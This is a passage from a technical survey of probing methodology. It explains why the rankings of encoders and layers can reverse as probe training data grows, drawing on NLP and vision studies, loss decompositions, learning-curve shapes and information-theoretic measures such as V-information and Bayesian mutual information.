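Another experiment from the same year did vary the number of labels, and the encoders kept their order. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) froze three encoders and trained the same classifier on each with 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet's labels. The classifier was a deep network, much more powerful than a linear probe. The table shows how often the correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses.

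| What the classifier receives | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC v2 vectors | 77.1 | 90.5 | 96.2 |
| AMDIM vectors | 67.4 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| BigBiGAN vectors | 55.2 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| Pixels (a separate, deeper network) | 44.1 | 83.9 | 95.2 |

CPC v2 leads BigBiGAN by 21.9 points with 1% of the labels and by 9.2 with all of them. Only the network trained on pixels moves in the ranking, rising from last to third and then to second as the number of labels grows. It has no pretrained encoder, so it must learn everything from the labels, much as a probe on an untrained encoder does.

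Reversals are easy to find when many more encoders are compared. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) trained linear probes on 169 image encoders, using anything from all of ImageNet's labels to three images per class. They sorted the encoders into five overlapping groups, and in every group the encoder that did best with all the labels was not the best with three images per class. In the table, the first number is the accuracy with all the labels and the second is with three images per class.

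| Group | Best with all the labels | Best with three per class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 networks | DINO: 74.2, 35.9 | MoCo-v3: 73.7, 40.4 |
| All convolutional networks | SwAV: 76.2, 36.9 | VICRegL: 74.8, 56.3 |
| Small vision transformers | MUGS: 77.3, 49.6 | MSN: 76.1, 60.4 |
| All vision transformers | MUGS: 80.9, 68.5 | MSN: 79.9, 69.8 |
| Any design or pretraining data | CLIP: 85.0, 62.9 | MSN: 79.9, 69.8 |

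In the first four groups, which contain only encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the order had already reversed at 1% of the labels (about 13 images per class). CLIP still led MSN at that point, 75.2% to 74.9%.

Two representations from the same encoder can swap ranks when the amount of probe training data changes. Dubois and colleagues compared vectors of 1,536 and 384 numbers from the small MUGS transformer. The longer vector was 0.3 points better with all the labels but 8.3 points worse with three images per class. If one study used the longer vector and another the shorter one, a researcher could mistake this gap for a difference between encoders.

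There are two reasons to be cautious about the table. It shows the winners among many encoders, so these are the most striking cases rather than typical ones. Dubois and colleagues also used different software and a simpler tuning procedure for the probes with few labels, so the training procedure changed along with n. But they treated both encoders in each pair the same way, and the larger gaps are too wide for tuning to be a likely explanation.

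### Scarce labels in recent models

The largest recent test on language models compared probes trained on a layer's original vectors with probes trained on sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one concept per feature. If the dictionary already has a feature for the concept the probe must detect, a handful of labels might be enough to find it. Sparse features should then do better than the original vectors when labels are scarce, even if they do worse when labels are plentiful.

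In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, with 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. Their main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one.

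They asked whether a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe on the original vectors, and keeps the one that does best on validation data, would end up with a better probe by also trying probes on sparse features. This tests what sparse features add, rather than simply ranking the two representations. On average, they added no meaningful improvement at any training size in either model, so the expected reversal did not happen, at least within this range. Because this result is an average over 113 tasks, there could still be reversals on individual tasks, and sparse features did occasionally win.

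The selection procedure used by Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a very small dataset can provide little evidence about which representation is better. With the fewest examples, the procedure usually selected a sparse-feature probe, because several probes had perfect validation scores and the researchers had chosen to break ties in favour of sparse features. Counting how often each representation was selected would have shown a preference for sparse features that came entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

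*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) reports a misleading pilot result that reversed with more training data. The study compared ways to predict whether a movement would be dynamically balanced, using models that generate human movement. In the pilot, which used 52 prompts for training and 12 for testing, a predictor with one explicit feature scored 0.832 and a linear probe on the best layer's 512 numbers scored 0.814. In the full study, the layer probe did better, overtaking the single feature somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. The pilot's 12 test prompts were also too few to establish which predictor was ahead.

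The same paper reports how two other gaps change as training data grows. For balance, a probe on the model's own estimate of the movement leads the layer probe by 0.081 with 50 prompts, 0.060 with 100 and 0.026 with 200, so the layer probe might catch up with more data. For the speed at which a jumping figure falls, the layer probe leads by 0.113 with 50 prompts, 0.076 with 100 and 0.075 with 186. The paper counts a lead as evidence about the model only if it persists as data grows. This standard is sensible, but a lead that persists up to 200 prompts could still reverse at 2,000.

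*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes rather than encoders, and reports that training size hardly affects the comparison. The probes were trained to recognise true statements from the vectors of Qwen2.5 models, with up to a million labels. One was an ordinary linear probe, and the others first compressed the vector to 4, 16 or 64 numbers. In 201 of 210 combinations of model size, compression and number of labels, the two kinds of probe differed by no more than twice the error expected from random seeds. The large disagreements that Eger and colleagues found were between much less similar probes.

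Some current studies compare methods at several training sizes by design. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders at seven training sizes between 1 and 256 labelled documents per class. In each of five random draws, every method receives the same documents, so no method can gain an advantage from a lucky draw.

### How common and how large are the reversals?

Zhang and Bowman's tables allow a count of how many pairs of encoders change order when the probe is trained on 1% of the labelled sentences instead of all of them. Comparing the eight encoders trained on 5 million sentences and one untrained encoder, using the better recurrent layer of each, gives 36 pairs per task. Four pairs change order on parts of speech and four on supertags, or 11% of the total. Six of these eight reversals involve the untrained encoder. Among the trained encoders, only two of 56 comparisons reverse.

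The results of Eger and colleagues point to a similar frequency. Their average correlation is roughly what you get when one encoder out of seven moves three places, which changes the order of 3 of the 21 pairs, or 14%. Both estimates are rough and depend on how closely matched the encoders are. They suggest that most pairwise conclusions hold when the probe's training size changes a lot, but that comparisons with an untrained encoder are especially likely to change.

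In the text experiments, the leads that reversed were small when the probe had plenty of training data. For the two reversals between trained encoders counted above, those leads were 1.1 and 2.4 points, and for the reversals between layers they were 0.6 points or less. Researchers often choose the best layer or encoder based on leads this small.

In the vision results, even larger leads can reverse when the probe has fewer labels. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, is an extreme case. In the data of Dubois and colleagues, its largest version leads the older SeLa-v2 by 9.5 points when the probe has all the labels, but trails it by almost 6 with three images per class. The same MAE encoder nearly ties the small MSN transformer with all the labels, at 76.0% against 76.1%, but with three images per class MAE scores 27% and MSN 60%.

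## Why do the learning curves of two representations cross?

If one encoder performs better with 1% of the labels and another performs better with 100%, their learning curves cross somewhere in between. This can happen because more labels reduce only part of a probe's loss, and the size of that part differs between representations.

### The three parts of a probe's loss

Let p be the true probabilities of the labels given the representation, and q the probabilities that the probe assigns. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write the probe's loss as

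loss = H(Y) − I(Y; φ(X)) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, the uncertainty about them without the representation. I(Y; φ(X)) is the mutual information, the amount by which the representation reduces that uncertainty. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the probe's probabilities q in place of the true probabilities p. It is zero only if the two are equal.

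The entropy minus the mutual information is H(Y | φ(X)), the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The divergence has two causes: the chosen family of probes may not contain p, and the probe has only n examples to learn from. If L_F(φ) is the lowest loss that any probe in the family F can reach on φ, the loss splits into three parts:

L(A, φ, n) = H(Y | φ(X)) + [L_F(φ) − H(Y | φ(X))] + [L(A, φ, n) − L_F(φ)].

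H(Y | φ(X)) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. If "running" has the same vector in every sentence, no probe can tell from that vector whether it is a noun or a verb. The first bracket is the probe's shortfall, which is large when the information is present in a form that the probe, for example a linear one, can't use. The second bracket is the estimation error, the extra loss from training on n examples rather than an unlimited number.

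None of these parts can be negative, and only the estimation error depends on n. The other two add up to the floor of the learning curve. The loss may stay above the floor even with unlimited data if the training procedure fails to find the best probe in the family.

Suppose φ₂ has a lower floor than φ₁. Then φ₁ has the lower total error only when its estimation error is smaller than φ₂'s by more than the gap between the floors. If φ₂ also has the lower estimation error at every n, the curves never cross.

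Dubois and colleagues give two extreme cases. If an encoder gives every input the same vector, the probe has almost nothing to learn and its floor is high. If an encoder gives every input its own dimension, a linear probe can fit any training set perfectly but learns nothing about new inputs. An untrained encoder is closer to the second case, since the probe must memorise many configurations of words.

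In the handwritten-digit experiment of Whitney and colleagues, the learning curve for raw pixels crossed the curve for the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. With 60 labelled digits, the probe's loss was 0.70 on the code and 1.54 on the pixels. With 31,936, it was 0.13 on the code and 0.10 on the pixels. The autoencoder computes its code from the pixels, so the pixels contain at least as much information about the digit. Their higher loss with 60 digits must come from the probe's shortfall or the estimation error, and most of it disappeared with more data.

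Dubois and colleagues estimated the floor and the estimation error separately for image encoders. They approximated the floor by the probe's error on its own training images, and the estimation error by how much the error rose on images withheld from the probe. A large SwAV network had the lower floor, and an MSN transformer had the lower estimation error. Consistent with these estimates, SwAV was more accurate with all the labels (76% against 74%) and much less accurate with three images per class (37% against 63%). A formula combining the estimates with two fitted parameters explained 94% of the variation in performance across all 169 encoders at training sizes left out of the fit.

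### Where the curves meet

Suppose each curve has the form L(n) = a + b/√n, where a is the floor and b sets the size of the estimation error. Let φ₁ have a = 0.30 and b = 2, and let φ₂ have a = 0.20 and b = 6. The losses are equal when 0.10 = 4/√n, so √n = 40 and n = 1,600. Both losses are then 0.35.

| n | Loss on φ₁ | Loss on φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
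| 6,400 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| 40,000 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In general, the curves meet at n = ((b₂ − b₁)/(a₁ − a₂))². Because the ratio is squared, halving the gap between the floors, a₁ − a₂, quadruples the number of examples at which the curves cross. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.10, they would cross at 6,400 examples, and if it were 0.01, at 160,000. It is therefore hard to predict whether the curves of two encoders with similar floors will cross within the available dataset.

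The form a + b/√n is an assumption. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews decades of work on these curves and finds no universal formula. A power law with a floor often fits well, but in one study of decision trees, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 datasets and a power law on 13.

Most probes trained on loss are trained by maximum likelihood. Viering and Loog report a theoretical result that the loss of such probes approaches a + d/(2n) nats for large n, where a is the loss of the best probe in the family and d is the number of parameters. If the family doesn't contain the true probabilities, d is instead an "effective" number of parameters. Two such curves meet at n = (d₂ − d₁)/(2(a₁ − a₂)).

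On a yes-or-no task, a linear probe has 769 parameters on BERT's vectors and 4,097 on InferSent's. If InferSent's floor were 0.05 nats lower than BERT's, the formula would put the crossing at about 33,000 examples. BERT would then do better in a study with 10,000 examples, and InferSent would do better with SentEval's 100,000.

Curves that fall at different rates can cross more than once. For example, 0.30 + 40/n and 0.20 + 5/√n meet at n = 100 and again at n = 1,600. The 1/√n curve is lower when n is under 100 or over 1,600, and the 1/n curve is lower in between.

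Zhang and Bowman's supertagging results give a rough idea of the rates for real probes. Fitting a + b/nᶜ to the error rates at their three training sizes gives c = 0.28 and a floor of about 5% for the untrained encoder, and c = 0.37 and a floor of about 13% for the forward language model. The fitted curves cross at roughly 30,000 of the 40,000 sentences. A curve with three parameters can pass exactly through three points, so the data can't test the fit, and the floors are extrapolations. But the fit is consistent with the earlier explanation of this reversal, that the forward model's vectors lack information about later words, which no amount of labelled data can restore.

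### Curves that get worse with more data

Error sometimes rises with more training data before it falls. The best-understood case is a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose error often peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of dimensions. The classifier can then only just fit every training label exactly, and doing so may require very large weights, which make its predictions on new inputs erratic. With more examples than dimensions, it can no longer fit all the noise, and the error falls again.

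*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the whole learning curve for a related method, ridge regression on random features. The error peaks where the number of training examples, n, equals the number of features, then levels off at a minimum determined by the features. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) finds similar behaviour in simple linear classifiers as the number of features varies.

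Because BERT and InferSent representations differ in length, a least-squares probe's test error would be near its peak at about 768 examples on BERT and about 4,096 on InferSent. The fitting method could therefore make their learning curves cross around either size, even if the two representations contain the same linguistic information.

How often this happens depends on the classifier. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves on 72 curated tabular datasets and tested whether each curve rose significantly anywhere or failed to show diminishing returns. About 14% did one or the other. The share was 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, which is closely related to least squares, 27.9% for neural networks with hidden layers, 17.0% for ridge classifiers and 5.3% for logistic regression. The test allows up to 5% false positives, so the figure for logistic regression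 is little evidence of a problem. The classifiers used default settings, and standardising the inputs largely fixed the neural networks' curves, so carefully tuned probes may do better than these figures suggest.

Accuracy can also get worse with more data and never recover, which researchers call dipping. Viering and Loog explain that this happens only when the model family doesn't contain the right answer and the training objective differs from the evaluation metric. Probing studies often meet both conditions, because they train simple probes to minimise loss and then report accuracy. Extra examples can move a linear probe towards the boundary with the lowest loss, even if a different boundary would classify more items correctly.

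### The parity example

A curve can also stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. This happens in the example Whitney and colleagues constructed, which compares a noisy copy of the label with the raw input bits. Each input x is a random string of d bits, and a fixed string s marks some of the positions. The label y is the parity of the marked bits, y = ⟨x, s⟩ mod 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise.

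If the noisy copy is wrong with probability α, a probe that repeats it has accuracy 1 − α at every n, and no probe on that copy can do better. The raw string x determines the label completely, but the probe has to learn s.

Each labelled example gives an equation for s. Suppose d = 3 and the training data contain 001, 011 and 110, all with label 1. The third position must be marked because 001 has label 1. The second must then be unmarked because 011 also has label 1, and so the first must be marked because 110 does too. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds s in this way for any d once the examples include d linearly independent strings.

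Among n random d-bit strings, the chance that fewer than d are linearly independent is less than 2^(d−n). When fewer than d are independent, some non-zero string has even parity with all n of them. A given non-zero string has even parity with one random string half the time, and so with all n with probability 2^(−n). There are fewer than 2^d non-zero strings, so the chance that at least one of them has even parity with all n is less than 2^d × 2^(−n) = 2^(d−n). For d = 20 and n = 30, this chance is below 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

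Accuracy on the raw bits rises abruptly near 20 training examples. With 15 independent strings out of the 20 needed, the equations determine the label of only one new input in 32, and guessing the rest gives an accuracy of about 52%. Averaged over random training sets, accuracy is about 81% with 20 examples, 89% with 21 and 94% with 22. If the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time, the raw bits overtake it at 22 examples.

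This crossing depends on the probe. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated. If s marks at least two positions, no single bit, and so no weighted sum of bits, is correlated with the label. With enough data, a linear probe trained to minimise loss therefore gives both labels a probability of one half. The table shows the three parts of the loss in bits, with α = 0.1.

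| Representation and probe | Remaining uncertainty | Probe's shortfall | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy, linear probe | 0.47 | 0 | Small after a few examples |
| Raw bits, Gaussian elimination | 0 | 0 | Close to 1 until n approaches 20, then close to 0 |
| Raw bits, linear probe | 0 | 1 | Shrinks with n, but the floor remains at 1 |

With a linear probe, the raw bits never overtake the noisy copy. A probe with hidden layers can represent parity but may not learn it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot learn general parities in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Barak and colleagues did train networks to compute the parity of 2 to 4 bits out of 10 to 30, but the error usually stayed flat for a long time before it dropped. A crossing therefore depends on the probe and its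 training procedure as well as the representations, so reporting that φ₂ overtakes φ₁ at some n means little without saying which probe was used.

### What changes the floor and the estimation error

Longer vectors usually lower the minimum error a linear probe can reach, because they give it more ways to separate the classes, but they also increase the number of weights it must estimate. Dubois and colleagues found this pattern across their encoders, and showed that it depends on the effective number of dimensions (the rank of the representation) rather than the nominal length. This fits the earlier comparison of two MUGS vectors, where the longer one was slightly better with all the labels but much worse with three images per class.

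This trade-off is common but not inevitable. In the same data, larger encoders had lower floors without higher estimation error, and transformers had lower estimation error than convolutional networks without higher floors. An encoder that lowers one without raising the other can stay ahead at every training size.

Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, reduces estimation error when labels are scarce and can remove the peak near n = d. However, a strong penalty that stays fixed as n grows keeps the probe from reaching its floor. The best strength therefore changes with n, and Viering and Loog recommend retuning such settings at every training size. A penalty tuned on the full dataset may be too weak for 1% of it, which would exaggerate the estimation error of the longer representation. A given penalty also restricts the probe more when the representation's values are small, because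 the probe then needs larger weights to make the same predictions.

A linear probe has more parameters when the task has more classes. On ELMo, it has about 46,000 parameters for 45 part-of-speech tags, but would have about 1.36 million for 1,327 supertags, more than one for every labelled word in the Penn Treebank training set. More classes also mean fewer examples of each. Zhang and Bowman's 1% condition has on average about 210 words per part-of-speech tag but only 7 per supertag. Because some categories are far more common than others, many supertags probably had no examples.

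Finally, the definition of L(A, φ, n) assumes independent examples, but words from the same sentence are not independent. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by replacing n with n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 words, with about 24 per sentence. If ρ were only 0.05, a value invented for illustration, those words would be equivalent to about 440,000 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, since the formula is meant for estimating averages rather than training classifiers.

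The correlation may also differ between representations. An encoder that mixes information from the whole sentence into every vector gives the vectors in that sentence shared information, which fixed word vectors lack. Zhang and Bowman reduced their data by removing whole sentences. Drawing the same number of words, each from a different sentence, would expose the probe to many more contexts and would probably help it most on encoders whose vectors depend on context.

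## Should a probe be given little data, plenty or an unlimited amount?

When two encoders' learning curves cross, a researcher who reports one score per encoder has to choose the training-set size at which to compare them. This choice is tied to how powerful the probe should be, because a probe with many parameters needs many examples. Researchers have argued for large training sets, small ones and the idealised case of unlimited data.

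### The case for plenty of data

Conneau and colleagues chose only tasks for which they could build large training sets, so that they could use powerful probes. A powerful probe trained on few examples might miss a property that the encoder stores in a complicated form, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the encoder had discarded it.

Their results somewhat support this argument. They trained both linear and hidden-layer probes on 100,000 sentences per task. For a recurrent encoder trained to translate English into French, the hidden layer added 6.0 percentage points on predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree (51.7% against 45.7%), 3.6 on detecting swapped clauses and 3.3 on detecting a replaced noun or verb. It added less than 3 points on six other tasks. The three tasks with the largest gains arguably need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

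A more powerful probe can also change a comparison. On the replaced-word task, a linear probe scored 69.9% on the translation encoder and 73.0% on an untrained version of it. A probe with a hidden layer scored 73.2% and 73.3%. The information was still there after training, but a linear probe could use less of it, so someone using only the linear probe could wrongly conclude that training had destroyed it.

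Even 100,000 sentences may be too few for some tasks. When the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it had only 100 sentences per word, and linear probes consistently beat hidden-layer ones. On this task an autoencoder scored 17.5%, against 88.8% for the untrained encoder, although an autoencoder has to keep information about words in order to reproduce the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it may store this information in a complex form. If so, a stronger probe with far more examples might recover it. (They trained the autoencoder on proceedings of the European Parliament and took the probing sentences from books, so it may also have represented some of the words badly.)

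A powerful probe with plenty of data may succeed regardless of what the encoder has learned. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves the whole sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an article that accompanies their paper, compares the encoder to a camera. A network can learn to classify images from a camera's pictures without the camera having learned to classify them.

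On the replaced-word task, Conneau and colleagues compared an untrained recurrent encoder with seven versions of it, each trained on a different objective. Six of the trained versions scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one, and the seventh scored 11 points lower. The researchers concluded that the architecture itself is well suited to representing sentences. But scores this similar are weak evidence of what the encoder learned from most of those objectives.

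### The case for a small training set

Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder fell much further behind the language model when the probe had few labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang suggest that less data might help because a probe should need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a label for every word. A small training set should therefore hinder memorisation more than it hinders learning the rule.

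They tested this on ELMo's first recurrent layer, along with other ways to restrict a probe. They shrank a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units, or lowered the rank of a linear probe's matrix. They also tried weight decay (which penalises large weights), dropout (which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs or units during training) and stopping training early.

One task was part-of-speech tagging. The other was to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "she was running the office", for example, the parent of "office" is "running". The control version of this second task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

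Cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400 raised selectivity on tagging while accuracy stayed similar, but it significantly reduced accuracy on the parent task. The table shows the effects of some other restrictions when all the training sentences were used. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by combining their two vectors through a single matrix.

| Task | Probe | Restriction | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
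|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | One hidden layer | None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | None | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | | Dropout of 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | One hidden layer | None | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
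| | | Weight decay of 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

For tagging, reducing the probe's hidden layer to 10 units more than tripled selectivity while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. A researcher can therefore limit memorisation without discarding any labels. Restricting the probe reduced accuracy more on the parent task, where weight decay raised the hidden-layer probe's selectivity by 6.9 points but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did little to raise selectivity for most of the hidden-layer probes.

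Selectivity is not a neutral way to judge cuts in the training data. A smaller training set contains fewer words to memorise, so control accuracy has to fall even if the probe memorises everything it sees. Shrinking the hidden layer does not lower the maximum control accuracy that the data allows. A rise in selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorises less readily, or only that it had fewer words to memorise.

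In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to selectivity itself. The best possible solution to a control task is to memorise the label of each word in the training data and give every other word the most common label. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

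However, even with full training data, selectivity can differ between representations that give a probe nearly the same accuracy. Trained on all the sentences, a hidden-layer probe tagged 97.0% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied much less on word identity when it used ELMo's second layer.

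*Designing and Interpreting Probes* found a similar conflict between ELMo's layers. With a linear probe, the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate at tagging, but the second was 5.4 points more selective. The first layer might represent parts of speech better, or it might just make words easier to recognise. According to the paper, this reopens the question of which layer is better.

The main objection to small training sets is that any particular size is arbitrary. Hewitt and Liang took their 10% and 1% conditions from Zhang and Bowman, who had chosen round fractions of one dataset. On supertags, the second layer of Zhang and Bowman's translation encoder scores 0.7 points higher than the first with 10% of the sentences but 3.9 points lower with 1%, so two researchers who both favour small training sets could prefer different layers. The right size would also vary with the task, since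 using less data did little harm to performance on tagging but hurt it on the parent task.

### Unlimited data and a perfect probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of holding the probe back. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between the representation and the label,

I(Y; φ(X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | φ(X)).

H(Y) is the same for every encoder, and no probe can have an expected loss below H(Y | φ(X)). H(Y) minus the probe's expected loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that extracts linguistic structure and one that learns the task, and a researcher should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, and train it on as much data as possible.

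The data-processing inequality gives this argument an awkward consequence. For any function f, I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X), so processing an input X can't add information about its label Y. For example, the last letter of a word can't reveal more about its part of speech than the whole word does.

Pimentel and colleagues apply the inequality twice. An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If every word in every sentence gets a different vector, one can in principle work out the sentence from the vectors. The sentence is then a function of the vectors, so it can't contain more information about the label than they do, and the two amounts must be equal.

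They consider the condition mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so the probability that two vectors coincide is zero if one ignores rounding. The proof isn't specific to BERT and applies equally to an untrained network that gives distinct vectors. With unlimited data and a perfect probe, trained and untrained encoders would therefore tie. The result would measure a property of the language, such as how much a word's context helps to determine its part of speech, rather than anything about the encoders.

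The condition fails for some representations that researchers probe, such as word embeddings and the vectors of Zhang and Bowman's forward language model, which lack information about later words. Encoders tie only if each of their vectors preserves the whole sentence.

### What happened with real training sets

Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information three kinds of representation contain about parts of speech in 11 languages. The representations were multilingual BERT, fastText (one pretrained vector per word) and one-hot embeddings (which initially only identify the word). For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with different settings, chose the one with the lowest validation loss and measured its loss on the test set. The table shows this test loss in bits for five of the languages. H(Y) was between 3.0 and 3.6 bits in all five.

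| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 |

In theory, fastText and one-hot vectors contain the same information about the tag, because both identify the word and ignore its context. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much. But the probe's loss was higher on BERT than on fastText in six of the 11 languages, which would be impossible if the estimates were exact. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data. The losses on fastText and one-hot vectors differ by 1.10 bits in Tamil, but by 0.24 bits in Czech, which has 185 times as much training data.

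The number of training words does not fully explain whether BERT or fastText does better. BERT did better in Marathi, with 2,997 words, but worse in Basque, with 72,869. The languages differ in other ways, including how well multilingual BERT handles them.

They also tested dependency labelling, in which the probe takes the vectors for a word and its parent and predicts the grammatical relation between them. Context matters more here, since "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". BERT did better than fastText in all 11 languages, but its largest advantage, in English, was 12% of H(Y), and its advantage in Turkish was only 1.2%.

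These experiments weaken the case for treating a probe score as a measure of information. The estimates change with the amount of probe training data, although the theoretical quantity does not, and most of the difference between encoders would disappear with unlimited data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but did not propose a way to measure this.

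Much of the later debate was about their choice of control. They compared BERT's vectors with a simplified version that keeps only the word, rather than comparing real labels with random ones. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that the two kinds of control are equivalent if the control is randomised, so choosing between them does not settle how much data the probe should have.

### Unlimited data and a limited probe

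Another way to avoid the tie is to restrict the probe while leaving the data unlimited. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, which measures how much a representation helps the best predictor in a chosen family V. If H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach without the representation, and H_V(Y | φ(X)) is the lowest with it, then

I_V(φ(X) → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | φ(X)).

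The last term is the floor of the learning curve. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it excludes any information a linear probe can't use if V contains only linear probes.

The parity example shows how much the family matters. The raw string has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, and a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time has 0.53 bits. For linear probes, the copy still has 0.53 bits of V-information, but the raw string has none if the label depends on at least two of its bits. So the two measures rank the representations in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

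A researcher then has to justify the choice of V. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes giving the probe the same form as a component of the network. Its probe has exactly the same structure as an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others, in order to measure how much syntactic information the transformer could use when computing its attention weights. English sentences contain an estimated average of 31.2 bits of information about their syntactic trees, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. It did not get comparable results from a similar untrained model, so a suitably limited probe can distinguish encoders that would score the same with a perfect probe.

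In practice, measurements of V-information still depend on n. V-information is defined using the best predictor in V, and finding that predictor may require more labels than anyone has. With a finite training set, the measured value includes estimation error.

### Information as a function of n

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include the amount of data in the definition of information. They imagine a learner, which they call a Bayesian agent, that starts with a prior over the parameters of its predictors and updates it after seeing n labelled examples, dₙ. One predictor uses the representation and the other does not. The Bayesian mutual information is the difference between their expected losses on new examples:

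I_θ(φ(X) → Y | dₙ) = H_θ(Y | dₙ) − H_θ(Y | φ(X), dₙ).

Here each H_θ is a cross-entropy. The learner supplies the predicted probabilities, but the average is over the true distribution of the data, so confident but wrong predictions do not lower H_θ.

This is why Bayesian mutual information can be negative, which ordinary mutual information never is. In a two-class version of Pimentel and Cotterell's example, two fair coins are independent, but the learner's prior gives them a two-thirds chance of matching. Without seeing the first coin, the learner has a loss of 1 bit on the second. After seeing it, the learner has a loss of 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 when they don't, or 1.085 on average. Seeing the first coin makes the learner's predictions worse, so the Bayesian mutual information is 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits. A probe's predictions can also be worse with its input than without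 it if the probe relies on chance patterns in a few training examples.

Processing can also raise Bayesian mutual information, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies. Suppose the probability of a label is 1/(1 + e^−(y − mean)), where y is a count and the mean is its long-run average. If the mean is 5 and the count is 7, the correct probability is 88%, but a learner that mistakenly estimates the mean as 6 would give 73%. If someone subtracts the true mean first, the learner gets the number 2 and doesn't have to estimate the mean from data. Subtraction is reversible, so it adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it still helps the learner. A pretrained encoder can help a probe in a similar way.

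Pimentel and Cotterell chose priors that make the two predictors identical before any training, so every learning curve starts at zero. As n grows, the Bayesian mutual information converges to the ordinary mutual information if the learner's family contains the true probabilities and some technical conditions hold. If the family doesn't contain them, it converges to the V-information for that family. Perfect and limited probes thus correspond to two possible end points of the curve, and encoders are compared by how quickly their curves approach the end point.

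At a given n, ranking encoders by Bayesian mutual information gives the same order as ranking them by loss, because the predictor without the representation is the same for every encoder. Pimentel and Cotterell acknowledge that they could have plotted the loss instead. They prefer their measure because it has a meaningful zero, the point at which the representation doesn't help at all.

### The curves for tagging and dependency labelling

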